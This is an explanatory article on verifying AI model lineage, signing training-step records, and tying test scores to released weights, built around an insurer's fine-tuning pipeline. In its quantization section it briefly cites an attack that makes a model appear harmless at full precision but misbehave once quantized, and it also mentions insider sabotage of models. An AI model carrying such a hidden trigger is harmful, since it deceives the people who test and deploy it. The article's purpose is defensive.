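Cisco tested its toolkit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it got four wrong. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports that 98.1% of the pairs the toolkit called related really were, and that it found 94.6% of the related pairs. Those rates fit three missed pairs and one false match. Cisco blames all four errors on extreme alterations, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes can explain why the toolkit missed related pairs,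 but not why it matched two unrelated models.

One false alarm in 56 pairs is a rate of 1.8%, though with so few pairs the true rate could be almost 10%. Cisco also supplies a database of about 150 base models to search. At 1.8% per comparison, checking a model unrelated to any of them would produce two or three false matches on average. The everyday rate may well be lower, because the test set deliberately included difficult pairs. Even so, a match is a reason to ask the supplier questions and doesn't prove where the model came from.

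The vocabulary failures matter to the insurer because they arose in continued pretraining for a specialist field. If the insurer rebuilt its tokenizer around insurance terms, the kit might no longer link the new model to the base, and then nobody could use the kit to reconstruct a lost record.

A test with a known false-alarm rate would be better, and *Independence Tests for Language Models*, by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, describes one. It tests whether two models started from independent random weights. Under certain assumptions about how the models work and how their developers trained them, the tester can generate artificial copies of one model that are statistically interchangeable with it if the two models are independent. The tester then compares the second model with the original and with, say, 99 copies. If the models are independent, the original has only a 1 in 100 chance of being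 the closest match, but this figure is reliable only if the assumptions hold.

### Parent, grandparent or cousin

A similarity score doesn't show which model came first, or whether there was another one in between. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to identify direct parents. (They call the result attestation, although it is a test and not a signed statement.) They take the suspected parent's weights θ_P, the suspected child's weights θ_C and the random weights θ_0 from which the parent's training began, and build a third model:

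θ_Δ = θ_0 + θ_P − θ_C

If the child came from the parent, this third model should contain what fine-tuning changed or erased. The testers give all three models the same questions, collect five answers per question from each language model, and turn the answers into vectors. A small trained network combines the vectors of the child and the third model. The score is the cosine between the combined vector and the parent's vector.

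In families of small image classifiers, the scores clustered at 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent, 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent and below about 0.20 for unrelated models. Across the kinds of model they tried, Shang and colleagues found that parents generally scored above 0.7 and unrelated models mostly below 0.2. They also offer a proof that only true descendants can pass the test, but it assumes that the difference between two unrelated models lacks the structure that fine-tuning produces, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The measured scores are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

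The insurer trains in three rounds, so its final model is three generations from the base model. If the classifier figures carried over, the final model would score around 0.4 against the base and fail a 0.7 test for direct descent. Comparing each saved checkpoint with the previous one avoids this problem. A bigger obstacle is that publishers seldom release θ_0. Shang and colleagues assume that the parent's owner gives it to a trusted authority, which suits a developer who suspects theft better than a customer checking a supplier.

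Chang and colleagues tested a similarity search on models whose ancestry was already known. They took 37 of Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose documents name their parents, and used Cisco's kit to find the 15 most similar models, or neighbours, of each in a catalogue of 184. Qwen models made up 12.0% of the catalogue but 20.9% of the neighbours of Nemotron models built on Qwen. They made up 11.9% of the neighbours of those built on Nvidia's own base models, and none of the neighbours of those built on Meta's Llama.

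The average shares of Qwen neighbours agree with the documents, but the shares of individual models overlap. They ran from 7% to 33% both for the Qwen-based models and for the models with Nvidia's own bases, so the share can't settle the ancestry of a single model. Under Cisco's own rules, statistical similarity alone is never enough to establish descent. A finding of descent requires official documents that name the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative analysis by a third party.

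VAIL's method, which compares how models behave rather than their weights, gave the same order. It also found that Qwen models made up 20.4% of the neighbours of Nvidia's own base models, more than the 14.9% expected by chance from Qwen's share of the catalogue. Nvidia has used Qwen models to write training data, which might explain this, but the study can't rule out other causes. Under Cisco's rules, training on another model's text doesn't count as descent. A list of parent models would therefore omit the outside model that wrote the insurer's 15,000 examples, so the record needs a separate entry for it.

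### Fingerprints

A publisher can make its model easier to recognise by planting a fingerprint before release. It trains the model to give particular odd answers to a few secret questions, and later asks those questions of any model it suspects is a copy. The publisher can do this without access to that model's weights.

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) describes a way to tie each answer to its question cryptographically. This makes it harder for a publisher to find odd answers in somebody else's model and claim afterwards to have planted them. For example, the publisher could list 256 possible answers and use a hash of the whole list of questions and answers to determine which answer belongs to which question, so that it can't choose convenient pairs. If an unrelated model picked from the list at random,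 it would get three given questions right about once in 16.8 million tries.

The arithmetic covers false alarms but not missed matches. Whoever takes a model can keep training it, and that may remove the fingerprint, which is why Russinovich and colleagues include persistence and robustness among the properties a fingerprint needs. A publisher that gets the wrong answers back therefore can't conclude that the model came from somewhere else.

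Planted fingerprints, which are secret questions a model has been trained to answer in an unusual way, mainly help the supplier. The insurer doesn't know the questions, so it can't use them to check what it downloaded. It could plant its own fingerprints before deployment to recognise a leaked copy. It should then record the questions and expected answers under restricted access, because otherwise a future engineer may mistake a strange answer for a fault.

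Some fingerprints do not have to be planted in the model. *LLMPrint*, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2026), searches for prompts that make a base model consistently prefer certain tokens, then checks whether a suspect model has the same preferences. In tests on five base models and around 700 fine-tuned or compressed variants, it recognised most descendants and produced almost no false alarms. An insurer could use a test like this on a model it can reach only through a supplier's interface, provided it has the suspected parent for comparison.

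### Guessing what was in the training data

Even with a perfect ancestry test, the insurer would not know what text the oldest ancestor model was trained on. If the publisher won't disclose it, outsiders can try membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data.

The simplest version uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss on a text suggests that the model was trained on it. But the loss is also low for text that is easy to predict. A model that was never trained on one insurer's policy will still have a low loss on it if half the industry uses the same clauses.

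Stronger tests allow for this by training reference models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the suspect model resembles. An outsider has no realistic way to do this for a large base model. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. A data-centre processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need 500,000 hours to train one reference model. One 500-token page would also leave little to detect, since it is a thirty-billionth of the training data.

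A deeper objection is that a test result can't prove a model trained on a document unless the tester knows the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it flags documents the model never saw. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 articles, of which 100 were in the training data, with a test that catches 30% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The test will flag 30 articles correctly and 99 wrongly. If the false-positive rate is really 5%, it will flag 495 wrongly.

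To measure the rate, the tester needs documents that resemble the disputed ones but were certainly not in the training data. Articles written after training ended mention different people and events, so a test could appear to work very well by separating old articles from new ones by subject, without detecting whether the model was trained on them. Training the same model again without the disputed document would avoid this problem, but only the developer could do that.

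Authors can avoid this problem by preparing before they publish a page. An author generates 1,000 random strings of equal length, chooses one at random to put on the page and keeps the other 999 secret. Because the published string was chosen at random, a model that never saw it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it the lowest loss of all. Zhu and colleagues use the same method with their artificial copies, and it gives an exact false-positive rate without any reference models.

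The method does not help with pages that are already online, and cleaning software may remove a string of gibberish before training. A model may also fail to memorize a string that appeared only once in its training data. A good match shows that the model learned the string, but possibly from another site that had copied the page.

The insurer can use a related test to find out whether its base model trained on a public exam. The engineer measures the model's loss on the questions in their published order and in 99 random orders. If the questions have no natural order, a model that never saw the exam is as likely to get its lowest loss on the published order as on any other, so the chance of that happening is 1 in 100.

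Long passages that a model reproduces word for word are also good evidence, if the prompt didn't contain them and they are too distinctive to arise by accident. A failed test proves very little, though. The insurer can file the test results with the base model's record, but it has to leave the entry for training data as "unknown".

The insurer can do better for its own corpus by setting aside a random 1% of its documents before training. These 120,000 documents would differ from the rest only by chance. If someone later uses membership inference to accuse the insurer of training on a letter, the insurer can run the same test on the set-aside documents to measure how often it flags letters that the model never saw.

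### Open data or a stronger model

An owner can avoid most of this investigation by choosing a base model whose publisher has released the training data. The insurer could then search the data for a complainant's article, compare the data with the insurer's own test questions, and check whether it includes a newly withdrawn dataset. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, which is inconvenient but feasible to store. The owner still has to rely on the publisher's claim, because releasing the data doesn't prove that the weights were trained on it and nothing else.

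The drawback is that the strongest model available may well have closed training data. How much this matters depends on the task. Starting from a weaker base may not hurt a model that sorts claims letters, particularly after further training on 6 billion tokens of insurance text, but it might greatly hurt one that has to reason about unusual disputes.

The insurer's continued pretraining takes only about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 200 hours on the same processor, so it can find out by training two base models identically and comparing them on its own tests. If the open-data model is good enough, the insurer should use it, because it can't later recover the records that a closed supplier keeps to itself. If it isn't, the record should include the scores that justified choosing the other model.

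Cursor is now training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Training from scratch would remove the inherited gap, but for a model the size of the insurer's it would take 2,500 times as much computing as the continued pretraining.

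## Recording each training and fine-tuning step

A signed corpus and a pinned base model identify what the insurer started from, but it also needs a record of what it did with them. The same documents and base model can produce very different results, depending on the code, the settings and the order of the steps. So each time a program turns one set of weights into another, the insurer needs a signed statement of which inputs, code, settings and software environment produced the output, along with the output's digest. *Atlas*, a design from Intel Labs for tracking models from data to deployment, requires such a record for every transformation, because somebody could tamper with the model after any of them (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025).

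### A chain of statements

The usual format comes from in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about the steps in making software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists the output files with their digests, and a predicate, which contains the signer's claims about them. Statements link up because the output of one step is an input to the next. In the insurer's chain, with invented digests cut to four characters, the links look like this:

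| Step | Weights in | Data in | Weights out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | a91f (base model) | 12 million documents | b40f |
| Supervised fine-tuning | b40f | 40,000 examples | 7c1e |
| Preference tuning | 7c1e | 10,000 pairs | e25d |
| Quantization | e25d | None | 03aa (release) |

To find out where the released file came from, an auditor looks up the statement whose subject is 03aa. It lists e25d as the input, so she looks up the statement for e25d next. After four statements she reaches the base model, a91f. The insurer has no knowledge of its own about how that model was made. If she finds an input that is neither the output of another step nor a recorded download, a step is missing from the record.

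A chain without gaps can still contain the wrong steps, so the owner can list in advance the steps it expects, their order, and whose key may sign each one. Spoczynski and colleagues describe how in-toto checks the statements against this plan. If the plan includes a step that strips customers' names before fine-tuning, a chain without that step fails the check even if all its signatures are valid.

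*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the layers of a record that an owner signs through Sigstore. The in-toto statement is innermost, an envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or public key needed to check the signature. Hashing the model takes little time. *Sentry* reports that hashing GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. The insurer's model has five times as many parameters, so at that rate hashing would add about two minutes to each step.

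### The record for the supervised fine-tuning

SLSA's build provenance is a ready-made predicate for such statements. Its designers had software builds in mind, but Spoczynski and colleagues noted early in 2025 that people were beginning to use it for fine-tuning. A shortened record for the insurer's fine-tuning could look like this:

```
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "weights-after-sft", "digest": {"sha256": "7c1e..."}}
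  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "supervised-fine-tuning-v3",
      "externalParameters": {"settings": "sft-claims.yaml"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "starting-weights", "digest": {"sha256": "b40f..."}},
        {"name": "tokenizer", "digest": {"sha256": "5d02..."}},
        {"name": "examples", "digest": {"sha256": "91c7..."}},
        {"name": "training-code", "digest": {"gitCommit": "e8a3..."}},
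        {"name": "settings-file", "digest": {"sha256": "2f6b..."}},
        {"name": "container-image", "digest": {"sha256": "c0d4..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "insurer-training-service"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "sft-0412",
        "startedOn": "2026-05-04T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-05-04T08:17:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
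        {"name": "training-log", "digest": {"sha256": "44ae..."}}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

A real file would also name its format and version, and use web-style identifiers for the build type and the builder. The build type identifies the general procedure. The external parameters are the options open to the person who started the run. Under SLSA, readers are supposed to check them because they come from outside the trusted system. Here the only external parameter is a settings file. SLSA recommends this arrangement because a reader can then verify one version-controlled file instead of thirty separate options.

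The list of dependencies is the part of the record most likely to be wrong. SLSA requires only "best effort" here, even at Build Level 3. If the training script downloaded an undeclared list of banned words when it started and dropped every example that contained one, the record above would still be valid but would not mention the list. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that dependency information in software builds is often wrong, and that in machine learning a missed dependency can mean a decision is based on the result of a different computation. The insurer can guard against this by cutting off network access during the run, so that a script fails if it needs to download an undeclared file.

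Under SLSA's rules, a missing field, a null and an empty list all mean the same thing. If the insurer used no outside models, it therefore has to state that explicitly, because an empty list is equivalent to leaving the field out.

No single system in the company holds everything in the record. The code repository has the commit, the storage system has the digests, and the scheduler has the times and the account that started the job. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a guide to ordinary software builds, calls such a record a "join across evidence systems". Most of the work is writing the program that joins the data, which somebody at the insurer has to do.

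### Six groups of claims

Tan and colleagues sort training claims into six groups. For the insurer's fine-tuning, they might contain the following:

| Group | What Tan and colleagues list | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Identifiers, digests, sampling rules | 40,000 examples, three passes, shuffled |
| Code | Scripts, configuration, commits | Commit e8a3, no local edits |
| Environment | Package lists, container image, library versions | Image c0d4 |
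| Hyperparameters | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, random seeds | AdamW, peak rate 0.00001, batches of 64, seed 17 |
| Compute | Processor type, driver and toolchain versions | Eight data-centre processors, driver version |
| Run metadata | Start and end times, log checksum, output digests | 17 minutes, log 44ae, weights 7c1e |

Sampling rules should be recorded with the data because a digest shows which examples were available, but not how often each was used. If the program is set to use the 15,000 examples from the outside model twice per pass, they make up 30,000 of the 55,000 examples used, or 55% rather than 37.5%, yet the dataset's digest stays the same. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* similarly distinguishes the datasets that were eligible for a run from the batches the program used. Logging the identifiers in each batch records how often each example was used, and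 the log is small, since 40,000 examples over three passes come to 120,000 entries.

The most common problem with the code entry is an uncommitted edit. If an engineer changes a line on the training machine and then starts the run, the record gives the commit from before her change. The training service can prevent this by fetching the code itself. The environment matters because a new version of a library may format prompts differently or change a default, even if the insurer's own code stays the same. The compute entry and the random seeds matter mainly for replaying the run.

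Tan and colleagues suggest hashing the hyperparameters and compute details, which lets a company publish the claim without revealing those values. The insurer still has to keep the originals, because it can't compute them from the hash. It should also add a random value before hashing, as it does for the entries in its corpus. Otherwise a competitor could hash every plausible learning rate and batch size until one combination matched.

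The start and end times allow a rough check on the rest of the record. If the examples average 500 tokens, three passes come to 60 million tokens. Training 8 billion parameters on them takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Eight processors that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would take 15 minutes. A recorded time of 17 minutes is therefore plausible, but a time of two minutes would mean the program probably skipped most of the data.

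### What each kind of step adds

In supervised fine-tuning, a template turns each example into the exact text the model receives, with markers for the question and the answer. The record should contain the template's digest, the maximum length and the rule for cutting longer examples, since a careless cut can remove the answer.

The record should also show which tokens count towards the loss. Suppose a training example has a 400-token customer letter and a 100-token reply. The model learns to write replies if only the reply counts, but if everything counts, four-fifths of the tokens it learns to predict come from the letter. If a customer asks whether the insurer trained its model to reproduce her letter, the answer depends on this setting, which may be a single line in the settings file.

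For preference tuning, the insurer needs to know who judged each of the 10,000 pairs and under which instructions. An instruction to prefer short answers and one to prefer answers that quote the policy will produce different models from the same pairs. If the instructions changed after pair 6,000, each pair's record needs to include the version that applied to it. Annotators can be identified by code instead of name. If one turns out to have clicked at random, the engineer can find that person's pairs and train again without them. She should also record which model wrote the two answers.

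Direct Preference Optimization, a common fine-tuning method, compares the model in training with a frozen reference model. The reference is usually the checkpoint the step started from, but it can be a different model, so the record should list its digest among the step's inputs.

Reinforcement learning is harder to record because the model produces most of the training text during the run. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The insurer doesn't use reinforcement learning yet. If it did, a digest of the task list would cover only a small part of what the model learned from. The record would also need the attempts and their scores, the version of the grader, and an image of the task environment, such as a simulated claims system with its test customers.

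The attempts take up little space. With 5,000 tasks, 16 attempts per task and 1,000 tokens per attempt, the run would generate 80 million tokens, about 320 megabytes. A grader hosted by an outside supplier is a bigger problem, because the supplier may update it halfway through training and change what the model earns points for. The insurer can at least log the version that the supplier reports with each score, and regrade a fixed set of attempts every day to see whether the scores drift.

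The 15,000 examples from the outside model need their own entry, with the model's name and exact version, the dates, the prompts, the sampling settings and any filter the insurer applied to the answers. A product name isn't enough, because suppliers often keep the same name when they switch to a newer model. The insurer should also save the terms of use in force on those dates, since some suppliers forbid customers to train competing models on the output.

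Many companies fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while leaving the base model frozen. In LoRA, the usual kind, the adapter for a weight matrix W consists of two thin matrices A and B, and the model computes with

W′ = W + sBA

where s is a scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at a typical rank of 16 contain about 131,000 between them, or 0.8%. The record must give the digest of the adapter, the digest of the base and the value of s. An adapter will load without complaint on any base of the same shape, including the wrong one, and the result is a model that nobody has tested. Gan and Ghodsi can compute a digest for every layer as well as for the whole model, which shows exactly which layers a step changed and which it left alone.

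Merging combines finished models without any training. The simplest version is a weighted average of two models' weights, θ = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B. The record must list both parent models, the merging method and λ. The merged model inherits both parents' training data and licence conditions, so its lineage has two branches, and an auditor has to follow both.

For quantization, the settings and both digests aren't always enough, because some methods also run sample text through the model to decide how to round the weights. That text is another dataset to record. The standard proposed in Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026) adds the rounding error for each layer, so that a reader can spot an altered layer. Sharif cites research on an attack, with a success rate of 88.7%, that makes a model look harmless at full precision but misbehave once quantized. The error figures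 may not catch that attack, because every layer's error will look normal if the attacker prepared the full-precision weights so that ordinary rounding brings out the bad behaviour.

### Who signs, and when

The engineer signs the corpus, but the training service should sign the training steps. The service computes the digests as it loads the files, so the record doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on which folder the engineer had open. The engineer is also the person a reader would suspect of tampering. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models, and a record signed by that intern would have been very weak evidence of how the models were trained.

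This works only if the training code can't reach the signing key. The engineer writes that code, and if it runs in the same place as the key, she can make the service sign anything. The recording program therefore has to run outside the training job. SLSA also tells readers to accept only particular pairs of signer and builder, so that they reject a record of a run on the insurer's production cluster if it was signed with the key for its test machines.

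If the engineer generates the settings file on her laptop and uploads it, the service can record exactly what arrived, but not whether anybody reviewed it. SLSA recommends that the service read the file directly from version control. The engineer still signs her approval of the run and her reasons for it, which the service cannot supply.

In SLSA, the builder includes the software, the hardware and the people who run the service. If the insurer's own administrators run the service, an outsider still has to trust the insurer. Renting a cloud training service brings in a second company, but that company may not be disinterested. Spoczynski and colleagues point out that a contractor can save money by shortening or skipping steps.

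The service should sign one statement before the run and another after it. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering the digests of the datasets in an append-only log before training starts. The second statement adds the output. A first statement with no matching second one shows that a run failed or that somebody abandoned it, which is useful when a company claims that it trained only once.

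A record written months after a run is much weaker than one written at the time. Its writer can hash the files now in the folder, but can't show that the program read those same files during the run. Experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases help reconstruct the run, though Spoczynski and colleagues note that the data these trackers store is typically unauthenticated. A late record is still better than none, as long as it gives the date it was written and has a label such as "reconstructed from logs".

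### Where the chain breaks

The continued pretraining takes about 25 hours on eight processors, so some of it runs overnight. Suppose the program crashes halfway through and the engineer restarts it from the last checkpoint in the morning. The weights resume from the checkpoint, but the program starts reading the data from the first document again and stops after the planned number of steps. The model has then been trained twice on 6 million documents and not at all on the other 6 million. The digests of the corpus and the weights are still correct, and so is the total number of tokens.

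To prevent this, the service should treat a restart as a new step. The first statement ends with the checkpoint, and the second begins with it and gives the position in the data. The checkpoint must include the optimizer state (the running averages the optimizer keeps for each weight), because a restart without it produces a different model.

A long run also leaves time for somebody to change the data. A program that checks the signed digest at the start and then reads from ordinary storage for 25 hours won't detect a file that changes in the tenth hour. To detect such changes, the program can hash each file again when loading it. Gan and Ghodsi built their system for this purpose, and it hashes data on the graphics processor as it arrives, up to 180 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. An ordinary processor is fast enough for 24 gigabytes of text but might not be for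 a large collection of images.

Merges go unrecorded because they are so easy to do. An engineer might average two checkpoints, see the scores go up, and release the result, leaving no recorded step that lists the released model's digest as its output. If both parent checkpoints survive and the merge was a plain weighted average, she can work out the proportions afterwards, because every merged weight lies the same fraction of the way between the corresponding parent weights, apart from rounding. She probably can't recover the proportions if someone has deleted one of the parents.

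If the insurer loses a private key, it can't sign anything new with that key, but anyone with the public key can still check the old statements. The insurer should archive its public keys and certificates with the records. If a thief copies the private key, the insurer has to revoke it, and without dated entries in an outside log, every statement signed with that key becomes doubtful, including the genuine ones. Sharif limits the damage by keeping a long-lived root key in secure hardware and using it to sign model keys that last only months.

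### Bills of materials and the IETF draft

A customer rarely wants the whole chain and is more likely to ask for an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a product. On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on what such a list should contain, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Agencies from all seven G7 countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued it with the European Commission.

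The guidance has 50 elements in seven groups. Several closely match the insurer's records, including a digest of the weights, the model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled from, the companies involved in each stage of training, the origin and labelling of each dataset, and the method used to produce any synthetic data. Another element is a description of the training techniques, with Direct Preference Optimization among the examples, and a developer can provide a link to a model card instead. The hardware element covers the machines that run the finished system, not those that trained it. There is no element for the commit of the training code or the digest of a checkpoint between two steps, so a company could fill in all 50 elements and still be unable to show how its model got from b40f to 7c1e.

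The elements are not mandatory, and the French agency ANSSI says in its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), that it expects them to change as the technology does. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software bills of materials until July 2025, liked much of the guidance but called many of the groups "hard to measure or even hard to define", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

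CISA and its partners then replaced the American baseline for software in general with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), dated 29 July. It applies to AI systems but adds no fields for them and refers readers to the G7 text. Two of its changes would still improve a training record. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) reports that a list must now cover components of components, with no depth limit, and that the list's author should distinguish missing information from information deliberately withheld. The insurer could then tell whether the author was never given a detail or chose not to disclose it. The baseline also adds a field for a signature, though Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that fully verifying a list's accuracy is beyond the baseline's scope.

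Adoption is at an early stage. The law firm Foley & Lardner, writing for manufacturers after the G7 guidance, describes AI bill-of-materials standards as "nascent" and advises buyers to demand the lists by contract, with updates whenever the vendor retrains. It also warns that a vendor's own statements may not be enough in high-stakes litigation. The insurer's best course is to generate the list from its signed step records, so that evidence supports each entry. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes an existing tool, kBs-aibom, that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved and attaches a pointer to the evidence.

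Sharif's proposal covers more of the model's life but has much less standing. He is the sole author, and he submitted the first version on 31 March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone may submit such a draft, and under IETF rules drafts should be cited only as work in progress. This version was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

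Sharif proposes a chain of five signed records, for the training corpus, the weights, the quantized file, the deployment and each output. A policyholder could then trace a letter from the chatbot back to a particular corpus. He says no production system signs outputs this way.

The chain records less about training than the insurer already does. It has one link from the corpus to the weights, and its record for the weights has no field for a base model, the training code or the settings. The insurer trains in three rounds on top of someone else's model, so it would need its in-toto statements to supply the details missing from that link. The insurer could use the draft's record for quantized files almost unchanged.

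## Tying evaluation results to the released model

The insurer's chain of signed steps ends with 03aa, the quantized file it wants to release. The chain records how the insurer made that file, but customers and regulators will also ask how well the model works, which is usually answered with a test score. A score is useful only if the reader can tell which weights were tested and under what conditions.

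Even professional testers can have trouble telling which model they tested. In independent tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused many questions about biology and cybersecurity, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer them instead. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the substitute answers, so its scores combine the two models' results. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a test of long tasks, the switch between models happened partway through a task and appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response. The insurer would have the same problem if its chatbot passed hard questions to a larger outside model.

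### What a test result has to name

The same weights can get very different scores under different settings. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, a model the size of the insurer's, on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. The model got 0.08% right with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The shorter limits cut it off before it reached an answer.

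Verma then took one fixed set of answers and changed only the program that picks out the final number. Three such programs gave scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. Scores also depend on the engine, the software that runs the model. A 2026 survey that Verma cites ran one reasoning model on five engines with the same weights, prompts and hardware, and its accuracy on the same mathematics test varied by 16.6 percentage points.

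Verma therefore lists what a record must contain before anyone can try to reproduce a model's output exactly. Applied to the insurer's test, with invented entries, the list looks like this:

| What to name | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Tested weights | Digest 03aa, 4 bits per weight |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | Digests of both files |
| Test set | Claims test, version 3, with 500 question identifiers in order |
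| Sampling settings | Always the most likely token, at most 1,024 new tokens, stopping rules |
| Software | Engine version, container digest, driver, attention routine |
| Hardware | One data-centre processor, model and memory |
| Batching and caching | Order of requests, batch policy, cache switched off |
| Scoring | Answer extractor version 2, grader model with its version and prompt |
| Raw outputs | Digests of the 500 answers and the score for each |

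The list includes batching because requests a processor handles together can affect one another's answers. Verma warns that even a complete list doesn't guarantee an identical result, but it does show where two runs differed.

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so the record should count reasoning text and answer text separately. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and kept the limit at 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning and scored 8.4%. Next to every score, the record should also give the share of answers that hit the limit.

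Many of the insurer's letters have no single right answer, so it might use another model to grade them. The grader's exact version and instructions then belong in the record, because a supplier's update can change the scores. Keeping the raw answers allows them to be graded again later, and 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each take up only about 2 megabytes.

The insurer can put all this in an in-toto statement like the ones for its training steps, with 03aa as the subject. The testing service should sign it with its own key, so that nobody can use the training service's key to forge a test result. Verma recommends creating the record before the run starts and rejecting any run that lacks a required field or identifies the model by a movable label such as "main".

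### Searching the corpus for test questions

Before relying on a score, the insurer should check its corpus, fine-tuning examples and preference pairs for contamination, using the text as the model received it.

Document digests rarely help here, because a test question usually sits inside a longer document. The usual method is to search the corpus for overlapping sequences of words from each question. Suppose a question begins, "A pipe bursts while the owner is abroad for six weeks". With sequences of eight words, the program stores words 1 to 8, 2 to 9, 3 to 10 and 4 to 11, then searches the corpus for any of them. If the 500 questions average 100 words, they yield 46,500 sequences. These fit easily in memory, so one pass through the 24 gigabytes of text is enough.

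The engineer has to choose the sequence length carefully, because short sequences can match stock phrases. "Subject to the terms and conditions of this policy" has nine words and would set off false alarms throughout an insurance corpus. Longer sequences avoid this but miss edited copies. With 13-word sequences, the program would find nothing in a copy where somebody had changed every thirteenth word.

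This kind of search misses paraphrases entirely. "The homeowner was overseas for a month and a half when a pipe burst" describes the same case as the original, but the longest sequence they share is "a pipe", and a French translation would share nothing. The 15,000 examples from the outside model are a particular worry because that model may have learned a public test and reworded its questions.

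The insurer can also search by meaning, using a program that turns each text into a vector and lists the closest matches for each question. A multilingual version can find translations. The search will also list other documents about burst pipes, so somebody has to read and judge the matches.

Training data can raise a test score without containing the test questions. The withdrawn documents in the *Our Own Jev* case had no exact matches in any of five test suites, yet one model did much worse on a finance test when trained without them. The documents may have contained paraphrases of the questions or just taught the model the same kind of task, and a word search can't show which.

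If the search finds 40 of the 500 questions in the corpus, the insurer should calculate the score with and without them. Suppose the model got 430 right, or 86%, including all 40 it had seen. On the other 460 it got 390 right, or 84.8%. The signed result should give both scores, along with the corpus root, the sequence length and the list of matches.

The insurer can't search the supplier's training data, so its best protection there is a private test that it writes from claims that arrived after the base model's release. The insurer should avoid sending those questions to an outside grader whose supplier may keep them for training.

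### Allow, quarantine or block

The insurer should write down the conditions the results must meet for release, sign them and enter them in a log before testing starts. Otherwise a manager who sees a score of 81% could lower the pass mark from 85% to 80%, and nobody could tell afterwards.

Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate that a model must pass before it enters any trusted environment, including those for training and fine-tuning. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans for malicious code. It can also use warnings from a sandbox, an isolated environment for trying out suspect files. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and always records the decision.

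In one example, a team downloads a checkpoint with no identified signer, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the file and lists the missing evidence. If a trial load in a sandbox triggers unexpected network connections, the gate can block the file.

Quarantine is useful because missing evidence and bad evidence need different responses. If nobody has run the contamination search, the insurer should hold the model until somebody does. If the model disclosed a customer's address in a privacy test, the insurer should block it.

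Tan and colleagues include only minimal tests, such as a check that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, so the insurer has to set its own pass marks. They plan experiments to measure how many threats the gate catches, how much delay it adds and how often staff make exceptions to its rules.

They don't specify who may approve an exception, and the insurer should. Suppose a model passes every test except the one on flood claims, where it scores 79% and needs 80%, and the head of claims wants it in service before the storm season. The exception should include her name and signature, the failed condition, the score, her reason and an expiry date. It should also identify the model by digest, so that it can't carry over to the next version. She might add a restriction, such as a human check of every letter about floods. The engineer who trained the model shouldn't approve the exception.

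### How much luck a gate lets through

Suppose the insurer tries 300 times to make the model disclose another customer's data, and the model never does. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that all 300 answers are clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%.

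For an insurer that sends 2,000 letters a day, 1% could still mean 20 disclosures a day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 prompts are ten templates with 30 names in each, and the model responds the same way to every version of a template, the insurer has run only ten trials. Ten clean results can't rule out a failure rate of 26%.

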